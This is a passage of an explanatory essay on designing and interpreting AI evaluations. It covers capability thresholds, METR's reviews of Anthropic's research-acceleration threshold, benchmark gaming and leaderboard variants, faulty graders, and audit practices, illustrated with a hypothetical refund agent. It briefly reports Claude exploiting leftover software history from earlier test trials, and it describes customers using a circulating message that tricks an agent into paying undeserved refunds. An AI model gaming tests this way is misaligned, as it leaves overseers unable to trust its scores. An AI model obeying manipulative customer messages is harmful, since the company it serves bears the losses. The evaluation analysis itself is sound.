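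For dangerous capabilities, Gekker and colleagues suggest a similar baseline, a level of ability beyond what attackers can already get elsewhere. Any threshold should still pass their three tests of being measurable, tied to the threat and easy to resolve. If it refers to "high-school level," for example, experts must be able to tell what that means and should agree, after looking at the results, on whether the system has reached it.

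### Ruling a danger in or out

Evaluators testing for a dangerous capability often want to conclude that the system lacks it. How strongly the system's failure on a test supports that conclusion depends on whether the test was easier or harder than the dangerous act.

| | The system succeeds | The system fails |
|---|---|---|
| Test easier than the dangerous act | The danger remains possible | Evidence that the system can't do it |
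| Test harder than the dangerous act | Evidence that the system can do it | The danger remains possible |

For the insider who needs help moving between machines on a power company's network, an easier test gives the model a map of the network and a working password and asks it to log in to the next machine. A model that can't do this, despite serious efforts to help it, can't do the whole attack. A harder test has the model break into a network with much better defenses than the real one. A model that fails this test may still be able to attack the real network.

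A failure on the easier test counts only if the dangerous act requires the ability tested. A model that can't write a password-guessing program may still be able to get the password by persuading an employee to reveal it. The evaluator also needs to run enough attempts. Ruling out a success rate of 10 percent or more with 95 percent confidence takes 29 independent attempts without a success.

The most useful test for ruling out a danger is a little easier than the danger itself but still too hard for the system. As systems improve, evaluators run out of such tests. In June 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 was tested on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks in the hope of finding an upper limit to its abilities (METR, 2026). It solved some that no public model METR had tested had solved, and METR couldn't establish a limit without more hard tasks that were ready to use.

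METR still concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. It had seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success, and the results fitted the trend from earlier models. These reasons are sensible, but relying on them requires judgment that a clear failure on an easier test would not. When METR (2026) assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran only a few tests of its own.

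### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's safety policy includes a cut-off for how much AI is speeding up AI research. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the version in force since July sets two conditions. The company must observe or expect that overall capabilities are improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. AI's contribution, as opposed to more computing power or other inputs, must also be a plausible cause of the faster improvement.

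*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public version of the risk report Anthropic published on its models in August with the private version METR was allowed to see. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private version, the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true factor was above 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two."

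METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

On the same day, METR released a broader assessment based on eleven weeks of work at the company. Its main estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have grown at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR would not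 be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or near 3. It guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 percent of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, concluded from it that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic had said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not because of what it had observed from current ones.

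The threshold does poorly on two of Gekker and colleagues' three tests. The rate is hard to measure because the result depends so much on the method, and well-informed people couldn't agree on whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold. Part of the trouble is that METR measured well-specified tasks, while the policy refers to overall capabilities. METR's comparison period also runs to October 2025, when AI may already have been helping with some of the research. The threshold does better on the remaining test, because it's easy to see why faster research would leave less time to notice and correct a problem.

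The measured rate falls in what EPA would call a gray region. With an estimate of 1.9 and an interval from 1.5 to 2.8, the chance that the true factor is at least 2 is probably not far from even. If missing a real doubling would be nine times as bad as a false alarm, the cost rule justifies precautions once the probability of a doubling exceeds 10 percent, so nobody has to settle whether the factor reached 2 before acting. On that assumption, the private figures from August were probably enough to justify precautions.

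The words "or expect" in Anthropic's policy have a similar effect. They let the company act before it has proof, and its November announcement made the difference between 1.9 and 2 irrelevant to whether the policy applies. But an expectation is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. It is also unclear whether the company should have expected as much in August.

### Does a pass-fail threshold tell people enough?

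Designers often build an evaluation around a single threshold, as with the Turing test. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argues that such an evaluation has an impact only in the short period when systems are reaching the threshold, because every system fails before then and passes afterwards. He would much prefer measurements that can follow improvements over orders of magnitude. Months of attention to whether a factor was slightly above or below 2 illustrate his objection.

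He is right about what evaluators should report. If the refund company's agents score 60 percent in January and 90 percent in June, both fail, but the second result is a good reason to plan another test in the autumn. A report that gave only the pass-fail verdicts would leave out this improvement. Anthropic's readers would likewise have learned more from "about 1.9, possibly well above 2" than from being told only whether the result was above or below the cut-off.

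The objection is weaker against thresholds for action. Somebody eventually has to release a model or hold it back, and a smooth curve doesn't determine which. A designer can reduce the problem by attaching different actions to several score levels. For example, the refund agent might draft replies at 85 percent, settle claims under $100 on its own once it scores 95 percent on them, and take on larger claims after a separate test for expensive mistakes. Each level makes a different range of scores informative to the company.

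Gekker and colleagues recommend testing within some margin below a dangerous threshold as well as at it, with easier tasks and checkpoints along the way. A model that completes nine steps of a ten-step attack gets the same result on a pass-fail test as one that completes none, but the evaluator should worry much more about it. The size of the margin should depend on how fast systems improve and how long it takes to respond. If a score rises by five points a month and new safeguards take three months to build, the warning has to come at least 15 points below the threshold. The margin has to widen when progress speeds up, because the same warning level then leaves less time to respond.

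Ngo raises another doubt that is harder to answer. He thinks the purpose of a threshold is to fix in advance when people will act, but he often sees evaluations for which nobody has worked out what the action would be. Adding more levels doesn't solve this, because those levels would have no action attached to them either.

### Fixed rules and expert discretion

Even a good threshold may not suit a case that nobody foresaw, so a company has to decide whether anyone may overrule it. A rule that leaves no discretion is quick to apply, and outsiders can check whether the company followed it. It also guards against wishful thinking, since a head of customer service who has already told the board about the savings will find it easy to believe that 189 is close enough to 194.

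METR's review of an earlier Anthropic report shows how discretion can prevent a false fail. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found that the evidence didn't adequately support this. The evidence included a staff survey with too few people and coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no." METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on that evidence alone, but by the time of the review there was other evidence, including METR's own tests, and METR agreed that the risk was very low. A rule that failed any model with a poor safety argument would have failed this one wrongly.

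The same freedom makes expert conclusions hard to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep it from helping other developers. It also says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that the unpublished case is stronger than the published one. That may be so, but readers can't tell whether it is stronger or weaker.

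Fixed rules can be influenced too, because somebody writes them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists an updated threshold for the automation of AI research among the changes to the company's safety policy. Updating a threshold may be reasonable as people learn more about what they are measuring. But when the company being judged can revise the rule, outsiders need to see the old version, the new one and the reason for the change.

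The refund company can have most of the benefits of both. Its rule might be that an agent passes if it gets at least 194 fresh items right in one attempt. The head of customer service may still reject an agent that passes, but must first give a written reason, such as a single $1,000 refund to a thief. Approving an agent that failed requires new data from a test agreed on beforehand.

This kind of one-way discretion suits decisions in which a false pass is much worse than a false fail, but it can also reject good agents. If the head of customer service vetoes one passing agent in four for reasons unrelated to quality, the chance of approving an agent that is 97 percent correct falls from 61 to 45 percent. The company should keep a list of the vetoes and check later whether the rejected agents were worse than the approved ones, for example by having the rejected agents draft replies to live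 requests.

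## How a sound score still leads to a wrong decision

Suppose the refund company's items, grader, scoring rule and cut-off are all sound. The company can still make a wrong decision, because people can misread a correct score, use it for another purpose, rely on it after it is out of date, make raising it the goal, or ignore it.

### A ranking read as a level

Two refund agents score 98 and 96 percent on the company's test. With real customers, they are right 94 and 92 percent of the time. The test ranked them correctly, so if the company had already decided to automate, it would have bought the better one. But if it took the 98 percent as proof that the better agent could work alone, it would lose 80 cents per request.

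The best-known evidence of this pattern comes from image classification. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, built a new ImageNet test set by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They collected photographs uploaded to the same website at around the same time, hired Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to check the labels, and chose 10,000 images. Then they tested a decade's worth of classifiers on the new set.

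Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, and the best original score, 83 percent, became 72. The order hardly changed, and a straight line described the relationship well:

$$\text{new accuracy} = 1.11 \times \text{original accuracy} - 20.2$$

A one-point lead on the old images therefore became a slightly larger lead on the new ones. The original leader dropped to third, but its score matched the new leader's to one decimal place.

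Recht and colleagues concluded that scores dropped because the new images were a little harder. Chance couldn't explain the drop, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is about one point. The newest models also lost slightly less than the older ones, when they should have lost the most if researchers had tuned their models to the original test images over years of reuse. When Recht and colleagues kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the original scores almost exactly, so a detail of how people select pictures changed scores by about as much as several years of research had.

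Moritz Hardt argues in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* that rankings, not scores, are the main scientific product of benchmarks. Salaudeen and Hardt (2024) tested this idea in *ImageNot* with a dataset the same size as ImageNet but otherwise as different as they could make it. When they retrained the main ImageNet-era designs on it from scratch, the designs ranked exactly as they had on ImageNet. Hardt and Guanhua Zhang have also shown that combined rankings are unstable.

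Order is enough for choosing among options when one of them will be used anyway. A developer might train small models on several collections of text to see which collection to use for a large one. It doesn't matter how well the small models do, as long as the best collection at small scale is also the best at large scale. *Signal and Noise* (2025) measures this by *decision accuracy*, the share of pairs that come out in the same order both times. If there are no ties, it has a simple relation to Kendall's *τ*, a common measure of agreement between rankings:

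$$\text{decision accuracy} = \frac{1 + \tau}{2}$$

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports a *τ* of 0.87 between its rankings on public and held-out tasks, which means about 93.5 percent of pairs were in the same order. The 25 entries form 300 pairs, so about 20 switched order. The rankings agree well enough for drawing up a shortlist, but a buyer choosing between two adjacent entries should test both.

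Rankings of language models are less dependable than rankings of image classifiers. *Position* (2025), which argues for tests designed for AI, points out that rankings are stable only if all the models learned from the same data. Language model developers each collect their own. Hardt compares the result to an exam in which a weaker student beats a stronger one by preparing better. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compares model rankings on two sets of math problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings differed at first but became much more alike once every model had the same kind of preparation before the test.

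The answer format can also change how models rank. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared its rankings with those of HELM, a large evaluation project, on 14 benchmarks. The average correlation was 0.74 on ten of them and 0.25 on the other four, where a free-form answer had to match a label exactly. The correlation on those four was probably lower because HELM had shown the models some examples first. Only three models appeared in both sets of results, so these correlations are rough.

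A reader can spot this mistake by looking for words like "ready," "safe" or "good enough" in a conclusion when the evidence shows only that one system beat another. To judge how well a system performs, and not only how it ranks, the company needs a reference point, such as the results of the same test on an older agent whose live error rate it already knows.

### A score made for another decision

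In October 2026, *Science* published a Microsoft study of MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system in which a language model simulates a panel of doctors who question a patient, order tests and agree on a diagnosis. According to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026), the system correctly diagnosed 83 percent of very hard simulated cases, compared with 36 percent for general physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80 and 47 percent.

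The test behind the hard cases is carefully made. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier version, built from 304 cases in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The doctor or AI system being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient. One model holds the case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it. Another model grades the diagnosis, accepting it if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the correct one. Physicians reviewed 508 answers from the model holding the case file and found none that gave away the diagnosis. They also graded 112 diagnoses themselves and disagreed with the grading model on five.

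So the scores are probably sound. Whether they justify an action depends on the action.

| Decision | What the study offers | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Pay for a hospital trial | A large lead over general physicians on two kinds of case | Very little |
| Build a product on the panel instead of a plain model | With OpenAI's o3, the panel matched the plain model's accuracy for less than a third of the cost of tests and visits | The same comparison with current models |
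| Give general physicians the tool as an adviser | Evidence that it finds diagnoses they miss | The accuracy of physicians who use it |
| Stop referring hard cases to specialists | Nothing direct | A comparison with specialists and hospital teams |
| Let it decide which emergency patients can wait | Some evidence that it recognizes common emergencies | False alarms, missed emergencies, and what happens to patients |

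The study compared physicians alone with the AI system alone, so it does not settle whether to give physicians the system as an adviser. On the emergency cases, a physician who always adopted the system's diagnosis would be right 80 percent of the time, and one who always ignored it would still be right 47 percent of the time. Physicians who could tell when to overrule the system would do better than either. If they followed it mainly when it was wrong, they would do worse than they do now. Only a test of physicians using the system can show which outcome is most likely.

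No specialists took part in the study, although, as 凤凰网 points out, cases this complex normally go to specialists or teams. The comparison with general physicians also depends on which resources the physicians may use. In the 2025 version, Nori and colleagues did not let them look anything up, partly because the published cases were online, and the physicians got 20 percent right. The later figure of 36 percent, with reference materials allowed, is fairer to them, though in practice they could also ask a colleague.

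The hard cases can't be used to measure how often a system would raise false alarms when sorting patients in a waiting room, because every patient in them was seriously ill. Suppose 20 of 1,000 people waiting have a dangerous condition. A system that flags 95 percent of the dangerous cases and 10 percent of the others will flag 19 patients correctly and 98 unnecessarily. A test made up entirely of sick patients would include the 19 correct flags but none of the 98 unnecessary ones. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure false positives and that their results did not establish that the system works in clinical use.

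KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers will next test waiting-room triage with Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, a step that fits the evidence. A hospital that skipped this test and used the 83 percent score to justify replacing triage nurses would be basing a wrong decision on a sound score.

Legislators can also make a wrong decision from a sound score. *Measurement to Meaning* notes that Article 51 of the EU's AI Act lists benchmarks among the indicators for deciding which models pose a systemic risk. Those models carry extra obligations. Most benchmark makers wanted to compare models' abilities, and if the scores don't also track risk, the law may impose the obligations on the wrong models.

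The simplest check is to fill in a planning page for the new decision and compare it with the one for the original test. If the people affected, the available actions or the consequences of an error differ, someone has to show that the old score still applies.

### A score that has gone out of date

A score describes a system at the time of the test, and a change of model can make it obsolete. With the same simple instructions on the 2025 diagnosis test, GPT-4o was right in 49.3 percent of cases and o3 in 78.6 percent. The orchestrated panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points across models, so a hospital's choice of model mattered more than whether it used the panel. According to 凤凰网, the best results in the 2026 study came with GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI had announced GPT-6 Astra the month before the study appeared, so the score of 83 percent may already have been too low for the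 best system a hospital could build. A hospital that rejected the technology because of an old score would risk a false fail.

The model can also stay the same while something around it changes. If the refund company's bank starts writing dates with the day first, an agent that reads 3/4 as March 4 may miscalculate the thirty-day limit. If the supplier adds a safety filter, the agent may stop answering questions about broken kitchen knives.

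Customers change as well, partly in response to the agent. Suppose the agent errs on 2 percent of ordinary requests, but a message circulates online that gets it to pay an undeserved refund half the time. If a share *s* of customers use the message, the error rate is

$$0.02(1-s) + 0.5s$$

This reaches the 5 percent limit when *s* is 6.25 percent. Once more than one customer in 16 uses the message, the agent costs the company more than it saves. Rerunning last year's 400 items wouldn't reveal the problem, because none of them contains the message.

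The company can notice such changes by having an employee check 100 randomly chosen live settlements every month, at a cost of $400. Suppose the agent normally errs on 2.5 percent of requests and the company investigates whenever the employee finds six or more mistakes. Chance alone would trigger an investigation in about 4 percent of normal months. If the error rate jumped to 8 percent, the first month's check would catch it 82 percent of the time. A rise to 4 percent would trigger an investigation in only about one month in five, but at that rate the agent would still gain the company 80 cents a request.

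The company shouldn't wait for mistakes to reveal changes that are known in advance. Its approval of the agent can list the model version, tools, instructions and safeguards it covers. If the supplier changes any of them, the approval can lapse until the agent passes the evaluation again.

### A score that has become a target

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. This happens because people shift their effort toward whatever raises the measure. Suppose a supplier has 100 hours to improve an agent that is right 93 percent of the time. Each hour spent improving the agent's understanding of the refund policy raises both its real accuracy and its test score by 0.02 points. An hour spent training it to imitate the wording of past test items raises the score by 0.05 points but does nothing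 for customers.

If the supplier spends all its time on the policy, the agent's score and real accuracy both reach 95 percent, and it fails the cut-off of 97. If the supplier spends that time on imitation, the agent scores 98 percent and passes, but it loses the company $1.60 a request because its real accuracy is still 93 percent. The score was a good guide to accuracy until the reward gave the supplier a reason to raise the score without improving accuracy.

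In April 2025, Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick had reached second place on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which visitors compared answers from two unnamed models and voted for the better one. But the model on the leaderboard was an experimental version that Meta had optimized for conversation. The version that people could download was added later and came 32nd. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a 2025 study by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the leaderboard before the release. With that many variants, some of the best one's lead could be luck, but luck is unlikely to explain a gap of 30 places between the two versions.

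Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, later acknowledged in an interview that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) cites this as an example of gaming. Each score may have been accurate for the model that earned it, but a buyer who combined them would have wrongly assumed that one model had earned them all.

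Branford and Kraft also cite FrontierMath, whose makers at Epoch AI kept OpenAI's funding secret until OpenAI had announced its o3 model. OpenAI's promise not to train on the problems was only verbal. They think such a deal invalidates the very idea of evaluation, which goes too far, because Epoch AI later compared a model's results on shared and held-back problems and found no significant difference. But that model was newer than o3, and because of the secrecy, readers in 2024 didn't know there was anything to check.

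Competition doesn't always ruin a measure. Researchers competed over ImageNet for almost a decade, and Recht and colleagues found that each point gained on the old images came with a gain of slightly more than one point on new images, so building a better classifier was apparently the easiest way to raise the score.

Near the top of the scale, a higher ImageNet score may have become a less reliable sign of a better model. *Are we done with ImageNet?* (2020) compared models' accuracy on the original labels with their accuracy on a more carefully made set. For the weaker half of the models, the two rose together in a nearly straight line. Among the best models the relationship weakened, and several were already more accurate than the original labels. Those labels were a useful target while models made more mistakes than the labelers, but after that a model could raise its official score by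 learning to repeat the labelers' mistakes.

Fresh items can reveal tuning as well as contamination. If the public score rises from one release to the next but the score on fresh items doesn't, the developer is probably tuning to the public test more than improving the model. The buyer should also confirm that the version on the leaderboard is the one for sale. Hardt's proposal to give every model the same preparation before testing helps a buyer who plans to train the model further, but a buyer who doesn't needs a score for the model as delivered.

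### A score that doesn't decide anything

Sometimes people read the score correctly but made the decision before the test. Suppose the refund company signs a three-year contract for the agent in July and tests it in August, when it scores 93 percent. The managers then order another test limited to claims under $100, on which it scores 98 percent, and send that result to the board. Both scores are accurate, but anyone who compares the dates of the contract and the tests can see that neither score could have stopped the purchase.

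A score can also make a judgment look like a measurement. Ngo, who objected to pass-fail thresholds, regards forecasts of AI risk as basically guesses. He argues that they depend on so many adjustable assumptions that a forecaster can reach almost any result, which makes a hunch look like a credible figure. He worries that safety evaluations will develop the same problem. Every arbitrary choice gives an evaluation's designers another chance to arrange the answer, so he recommends keeping evaluations simple enough for onlookers to see that the designers could not have done this.

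The refund company has such choices even after the test is over. Reweighting its 96 percent score to match the live share of disputed requests turned a gain into a loss of about $1.20 a request. If someone decides that a wrong settlement costs only $50 instead of $76, the loss becomes a gain of nearly 50 cents. Using the uncorrected 96 percent as well raises the gain to $1.84. Each figure follows from its assumptions, so a manager who wants the agent approved can present a positive one.

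The best reply to Ngo is that the judgment exists whether or not anyone writes it down, and that writing it down lets other people find the mistakes. One of his examples is a forecast by Ajeya Cotra that used comparisons with biological brains to put transformative AI about 30 years away. A reader answered that its most obvious fault was logical. Even if the method was sound, it gave an upper limit, which the forecast presented as a middle estimate. Critics could make that point because Cotra had published the reasoning and not just a hunch that AI was 30 years away.

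This reply justifies publishing the working, but not the headline number. The refund company should show the head of customer service the whole range, from a loss of $1.20 to a gain of $1.84, along with the assumption behind each end. Because the range includes both losses and gains, the test hasn't settled whether to approve the agent. If the head of customer service approves it anyway, the record should describe the approval as a judgment and name the person who made it.

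Ngo also expects model releases, demonstrations and alarming incidents to drive action more than evaluations do, so a sound score may change nothing even if nobody misuses it.

### Who sets the measure and who bears its errors

Branford and Kraft are concerned more with who has power over scores than with how accurate the scores are. Winning on a prominent benchmark brings a developer prestige, citations, trust and influence. As competitive systems become more expensive to build, those rewards increasingly go to a few well-funded companies. An earlier analysis that Kraft worked on found that the popular question-answering benchmarks it examined came mostly from elite Western institutions, and that several of the 20 datasets had a disproportionate number of questions about men or Western places. A model can do well on such a test while serving other users badly.

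They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young to argue that these practices contribute to four forms of oppression: exploitation, marginalization, powerlessness and cultural imperialism. Those harmed include small laboratories, users poorly represented in the data, and workers who write and label test items for low and unstable pay. These harms can arise without bad intentions. A developer reports a score on the usual benchmark because its competitors do, which makes the benchmark harder for the next developer to avoid.

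Some of their claims are too strong. They call many benchmarks largely useless, relying on Bean and colleagues' finding that nearly half of 445 benchmarks came with no evidence that they measured what they were supposed to. Missing evidence is a reason to doubt a test, but it doesn't show that the test fails. ImageNet's rankings proved dependable, although Hardt says benchmarks like it followed no scientific principles. AI companies' commercial interests are likewise a good reason to check their results, but don't make the results false.

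The point about who bears the errors doesn't depend on those claims, and it applies even to the refund company's careful calculation. Suppose the agent handles 10,000 requests with an error rate of 2 percent. The company gains $24,000. The 200 mistakes include 100 wrong refusals, which cost customers an average of $150 each, or $15,000 in total. The $80 per mistake on the planning page covers only damage to the company. The customers didn't help write the page, and their losses appear on it only if they complain or leave.

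Counting the customers' losses in full would reduce the gain to $9,000, which might still be enough for the head of customer service to approve the agent. But it would also show the value of letting customers ask an employee to review a refusal. If reviews recovered two-thirds of the losses, customers would get back $10,000. At $4 each, the company could run up to 2,500 reviews without spending more than that.

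## Checking the whole instrument before relying on it

A reviewer can find signs of many of these failures before anyone acts on a score. Anthropic doesn't take evaluation scores at face value until someone has looked into the details and read some transcripts. The refund company can follow the same rule, and should start its review before it tests the agent.

### Three systems with predictable scores

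The company first runs the test on three stand-ins for the agent. The first replays settlements that two employees have agreed are correct, so it should pass every item. If it fails one, the answer key or the grader is probably wrong. The second pays whatever the customer asks for. The third returns an empty reply to every message, and if it passes an item, the grader has the same fault that Zhu and colleagues found in τ-bench.

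The generous program shows how high a score can be without any skill. If customers ask for exactly the right amount in 170 of the 200 items, the program scores 85 percent without consulting the refund policy. An agent's score of 85 percent would then be no evidence that it can apply the policy.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, ran this kind of check on R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model reads records of agents' behavior and labels each one safe or unsafe. Its main score is F1, which combines precision and recall for the "unsafe" label. If a share *π* of the records is unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" has a recall of 1 and a precision of *π*, which gives

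$$F_1 = \frac{2\pi}{1+\pi} = \frac{2 \times 0.527}{1.527} \approx 0.690$$

Five of the 21 models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some extent. A buyer who ranked by F1 would have preferred the program to all five. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on safe records and the accuracy on unsafe ones, gives the program 0.5, the same as guessing.

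Stand-ins can also expose faults in the software that runs the test. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes such a fault in an evaluation built on τ-bench. τ-bench's scoring program works out the right final state of the database by resetting the database, carrying out the reference solution and leaving the result in place. Chen's software scored each conversation separately after it had ended, so it was comparing the reference solution with itself. Even an agent that did nothing would have passed this database check. Over 4,320 conversations, the agents appeared to succeed 94.3 percent of the time. When Chen replayed their recorded actions on a clean database, the rate was 65.5 percent. The correction lowered each agent's score by between 24 and 34 points and put a different agent in first place.

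Chen then planted 21 faults in each of three test environments to see whether a set of automatic checks, including cases with known answers, would catch them. The checks caught 56 of the 63 faults and raised no alarms when no fault was planted. None of them caught a grader that was too lenient about numbers, so people still have to look at items and verdicts.

### Items, records and verdicts

Next, someone who didn't write the items should solve about 20 of them, using only the information and tools the agent gets. Anthropic reports that METR found tasks in its own benchmark that told agents to reach a certain score, while the graders required them to exceed it. Models that followed the instructions failed. A person who stopped at the stated score would also have failed, and would have objected to the grading.

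The person checking the evaluation should work in the real test environment rather than from a list of questions and answers. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) points out that in agent benchmarks, correctness depends on how the instructions, reference programs, grading code and software environment interact. A review of the answer key alone can miss errors in how these parts interact.

Tasks that every agent fails deserve attention first. Anthropic says that when a leading model never succeeds at a task over many trials, the task is usually broken. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce research results. An Anthropic researcher then found vague instructions, tasks whose results nobody could reproduce exactly, and a grader that rejected 96.12 because it expected 96.124991. After repairs, and with less restrictive agent software, the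 model scored 95 percent. Because the software changed too, the 53-point rise doesn't show how much the faults alone had lowered the score.

After the agent takes the test, people should read the complete records of its trials. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes each recorded failure to the agent, the grader, or a broken task, or marks it as having too little evidence to tell. The refund company also needs to read the records of trials the agent passed. In some internal tests, Anthropic saw Claude gain an unfair advantage by examining the software history left by earlier trials.

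Records can also be wrong. Chen cites a report on a public archive of τ-bench results, in which the scoring program had added reference actions to the end of 1,523 of 2,334 airline records. In 58 of them, the complete reference solution appeared although the agent had used no tools.

The company might read all eight of its agent's failures and 30 of its 192 passes. If all 30 passes are sound, it can be 95 percent confident only that fewer than about one pass in ten is wrong. But two wrong passes among the 192 would lower the agent's score to the required 95 percent. Reading 30 passes may reveal a fault nobody had thought of, but it can't establish that the score is right.

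An employee should also regrade a sample without knowing the grader's verdict or which agent did the work. Sometimes the record doesn't show whether a settlement was correct, perhaps because nobody logged the bank's response. Chen describes a method by Gao and Zhou that labels such cases "unknown" and reports a range. If 186 of the refund settlements are clearly correct, six are unknown and eight are wrong, the score is between 93 percent (186/200) and 96 percent (192/200). The required level is inside that range, so the company should find out what happened to the six unknown payments.

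### The rule and the second run

Evaluators have to set the decision rule before they test the agent. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) offers a template in which researchers commit in advance to the main outcome, the statistical test and the decision rule, and also disclose how many versions of the instructions they tried.

In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026), the researchers went further. On March 25, 2026, they registered their procedure, thresholds and criteria for choosing future models, then tested six models released after that date. Nobody could have adjusted the procedure to suit those models' results. The refund company could likewise write the rule for its supplier's next update before the update comes out.

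A rule can also allow for inconclusive results. *Scores Alone Do Not Prove Discovery* (2026), a protocol for auditing AI research agents, requires the lower confidence limit of an improvement to reach the smallest gain worth having. If some checks remain unresolved, the verdict is "inconclusive." Every audit counts against a fixed allowance for errors, even if it is abandoned, so nobody can quietly drop runs that are going badly. The refund company should decide beforehand what an inconclusive result would mean. Keeping review in the meantime costs money if the agent is good.

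Then the company repeats the run. If half the variation in results comes from the agent's own inconsistency, as in the earlier example, the difference between two runs of the same 200 items has a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. A second score of 95 percent would be unremarkable, while 91 would suggest that something had changed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a provider may serve a degraded version of a model, for example because of a configuration change, and that the total score may not reveal it. It recommends keeping full logs and recording the model version, provider and all settings, which would help the company find the cause.

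Conclusions about groups of systems need to be tested again on other systems. Among the first seven models Wang and colleagues tested, those that were better at recognizing safe records seemed worse at refusing harmful tasks, with a correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was 0.02. When they repeatedly drew seven of the 18 at random, a quarter of the draws gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative.

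A buyer who receives only a finished score can't do most of these checks, but can ask the seller for the dated rule, a random sample of complete records, the score of a system that does nothing, and the results on every item. Item results can reveal patterns that don't show in a total. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* analyzed a test of simple deduction with questions such as which animal Emily the wolf fears. The items fell into groups by the animal in the answer, so the models' scores seem to have depended partly on which animals they tended to name.

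### What can fail in each part

In this table, a wrong choice means picking the worse of two systems or taking an action that the evidence doesn't support.

| Part | Silent assumption | Check that exposes a failure | Likely wrong decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision | The result could change what happens | Ask the decision maker what would follow from each possible score | Wrong choice, made before the test |
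| Task | The tools, instructions and effort match live use | Compare the settings, then compare test results with drafts for real customers | False pass if the test is easier than the work |
| Items | They represent live requests, and their keys are right | Compare the mix with the log and solve a sample by hand | False pass if hard cases are missing; false fail if keys are wrong |
| Trials | Each starts clean, and the results would repeat | Read complete records and run the test again | False pass if an agent can find earlier answers; either error if results vary |
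| Grader | It accepts right work and rejects wrong work, equally for every system | Run the three stand-ins and regrade a sample blind | False pass if lenient; false fail if rigid; wrong choice if it favors one system |
| Aggregation | All failures cost the same, and good results can make up for bad ones | Recalculate with real costs and separate groups of customers | Wrong choice, or a false pass if rare failures are expensive |
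| Cut-off and rule | They reflect the costs, and nobody chose them after seeing the score | Check the date of the rule and work out what it does to agents of known quality | False pass if too lenient; false fail if too strict |
| Later use | The system, the customers and the decision are still the same | Compare versions and dates, and check live results | False pass if customers have learned to exploit the agent; false fail if the agent has improved |

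In tests of dangerous capabilities, some of these errors have the opposite effect. A rigid grader that rejects a working attack makes a dangerous model look safe, so the model passes when it should fail.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Few companies can afford to check everything in the table thoroughly. To find out which assumptions matter, the designer changes one, leaves the others alone, and sees whether the decision changes. These are the refund company's results:

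| What changes | Correct settlements | Gain per request if the agent works alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing: the score as reported | 96% | $0.80 |
| Allow for sampling error | 92.3% to 98.0% | −$2.16 to $2.40 |
| Use the live mix of requests | 93.5% | −$1.20 |
| Correct for the grader's mistakes | 93.9% | −$0.90 |
| Count what each failure really costs | 96% | −$8.44 |

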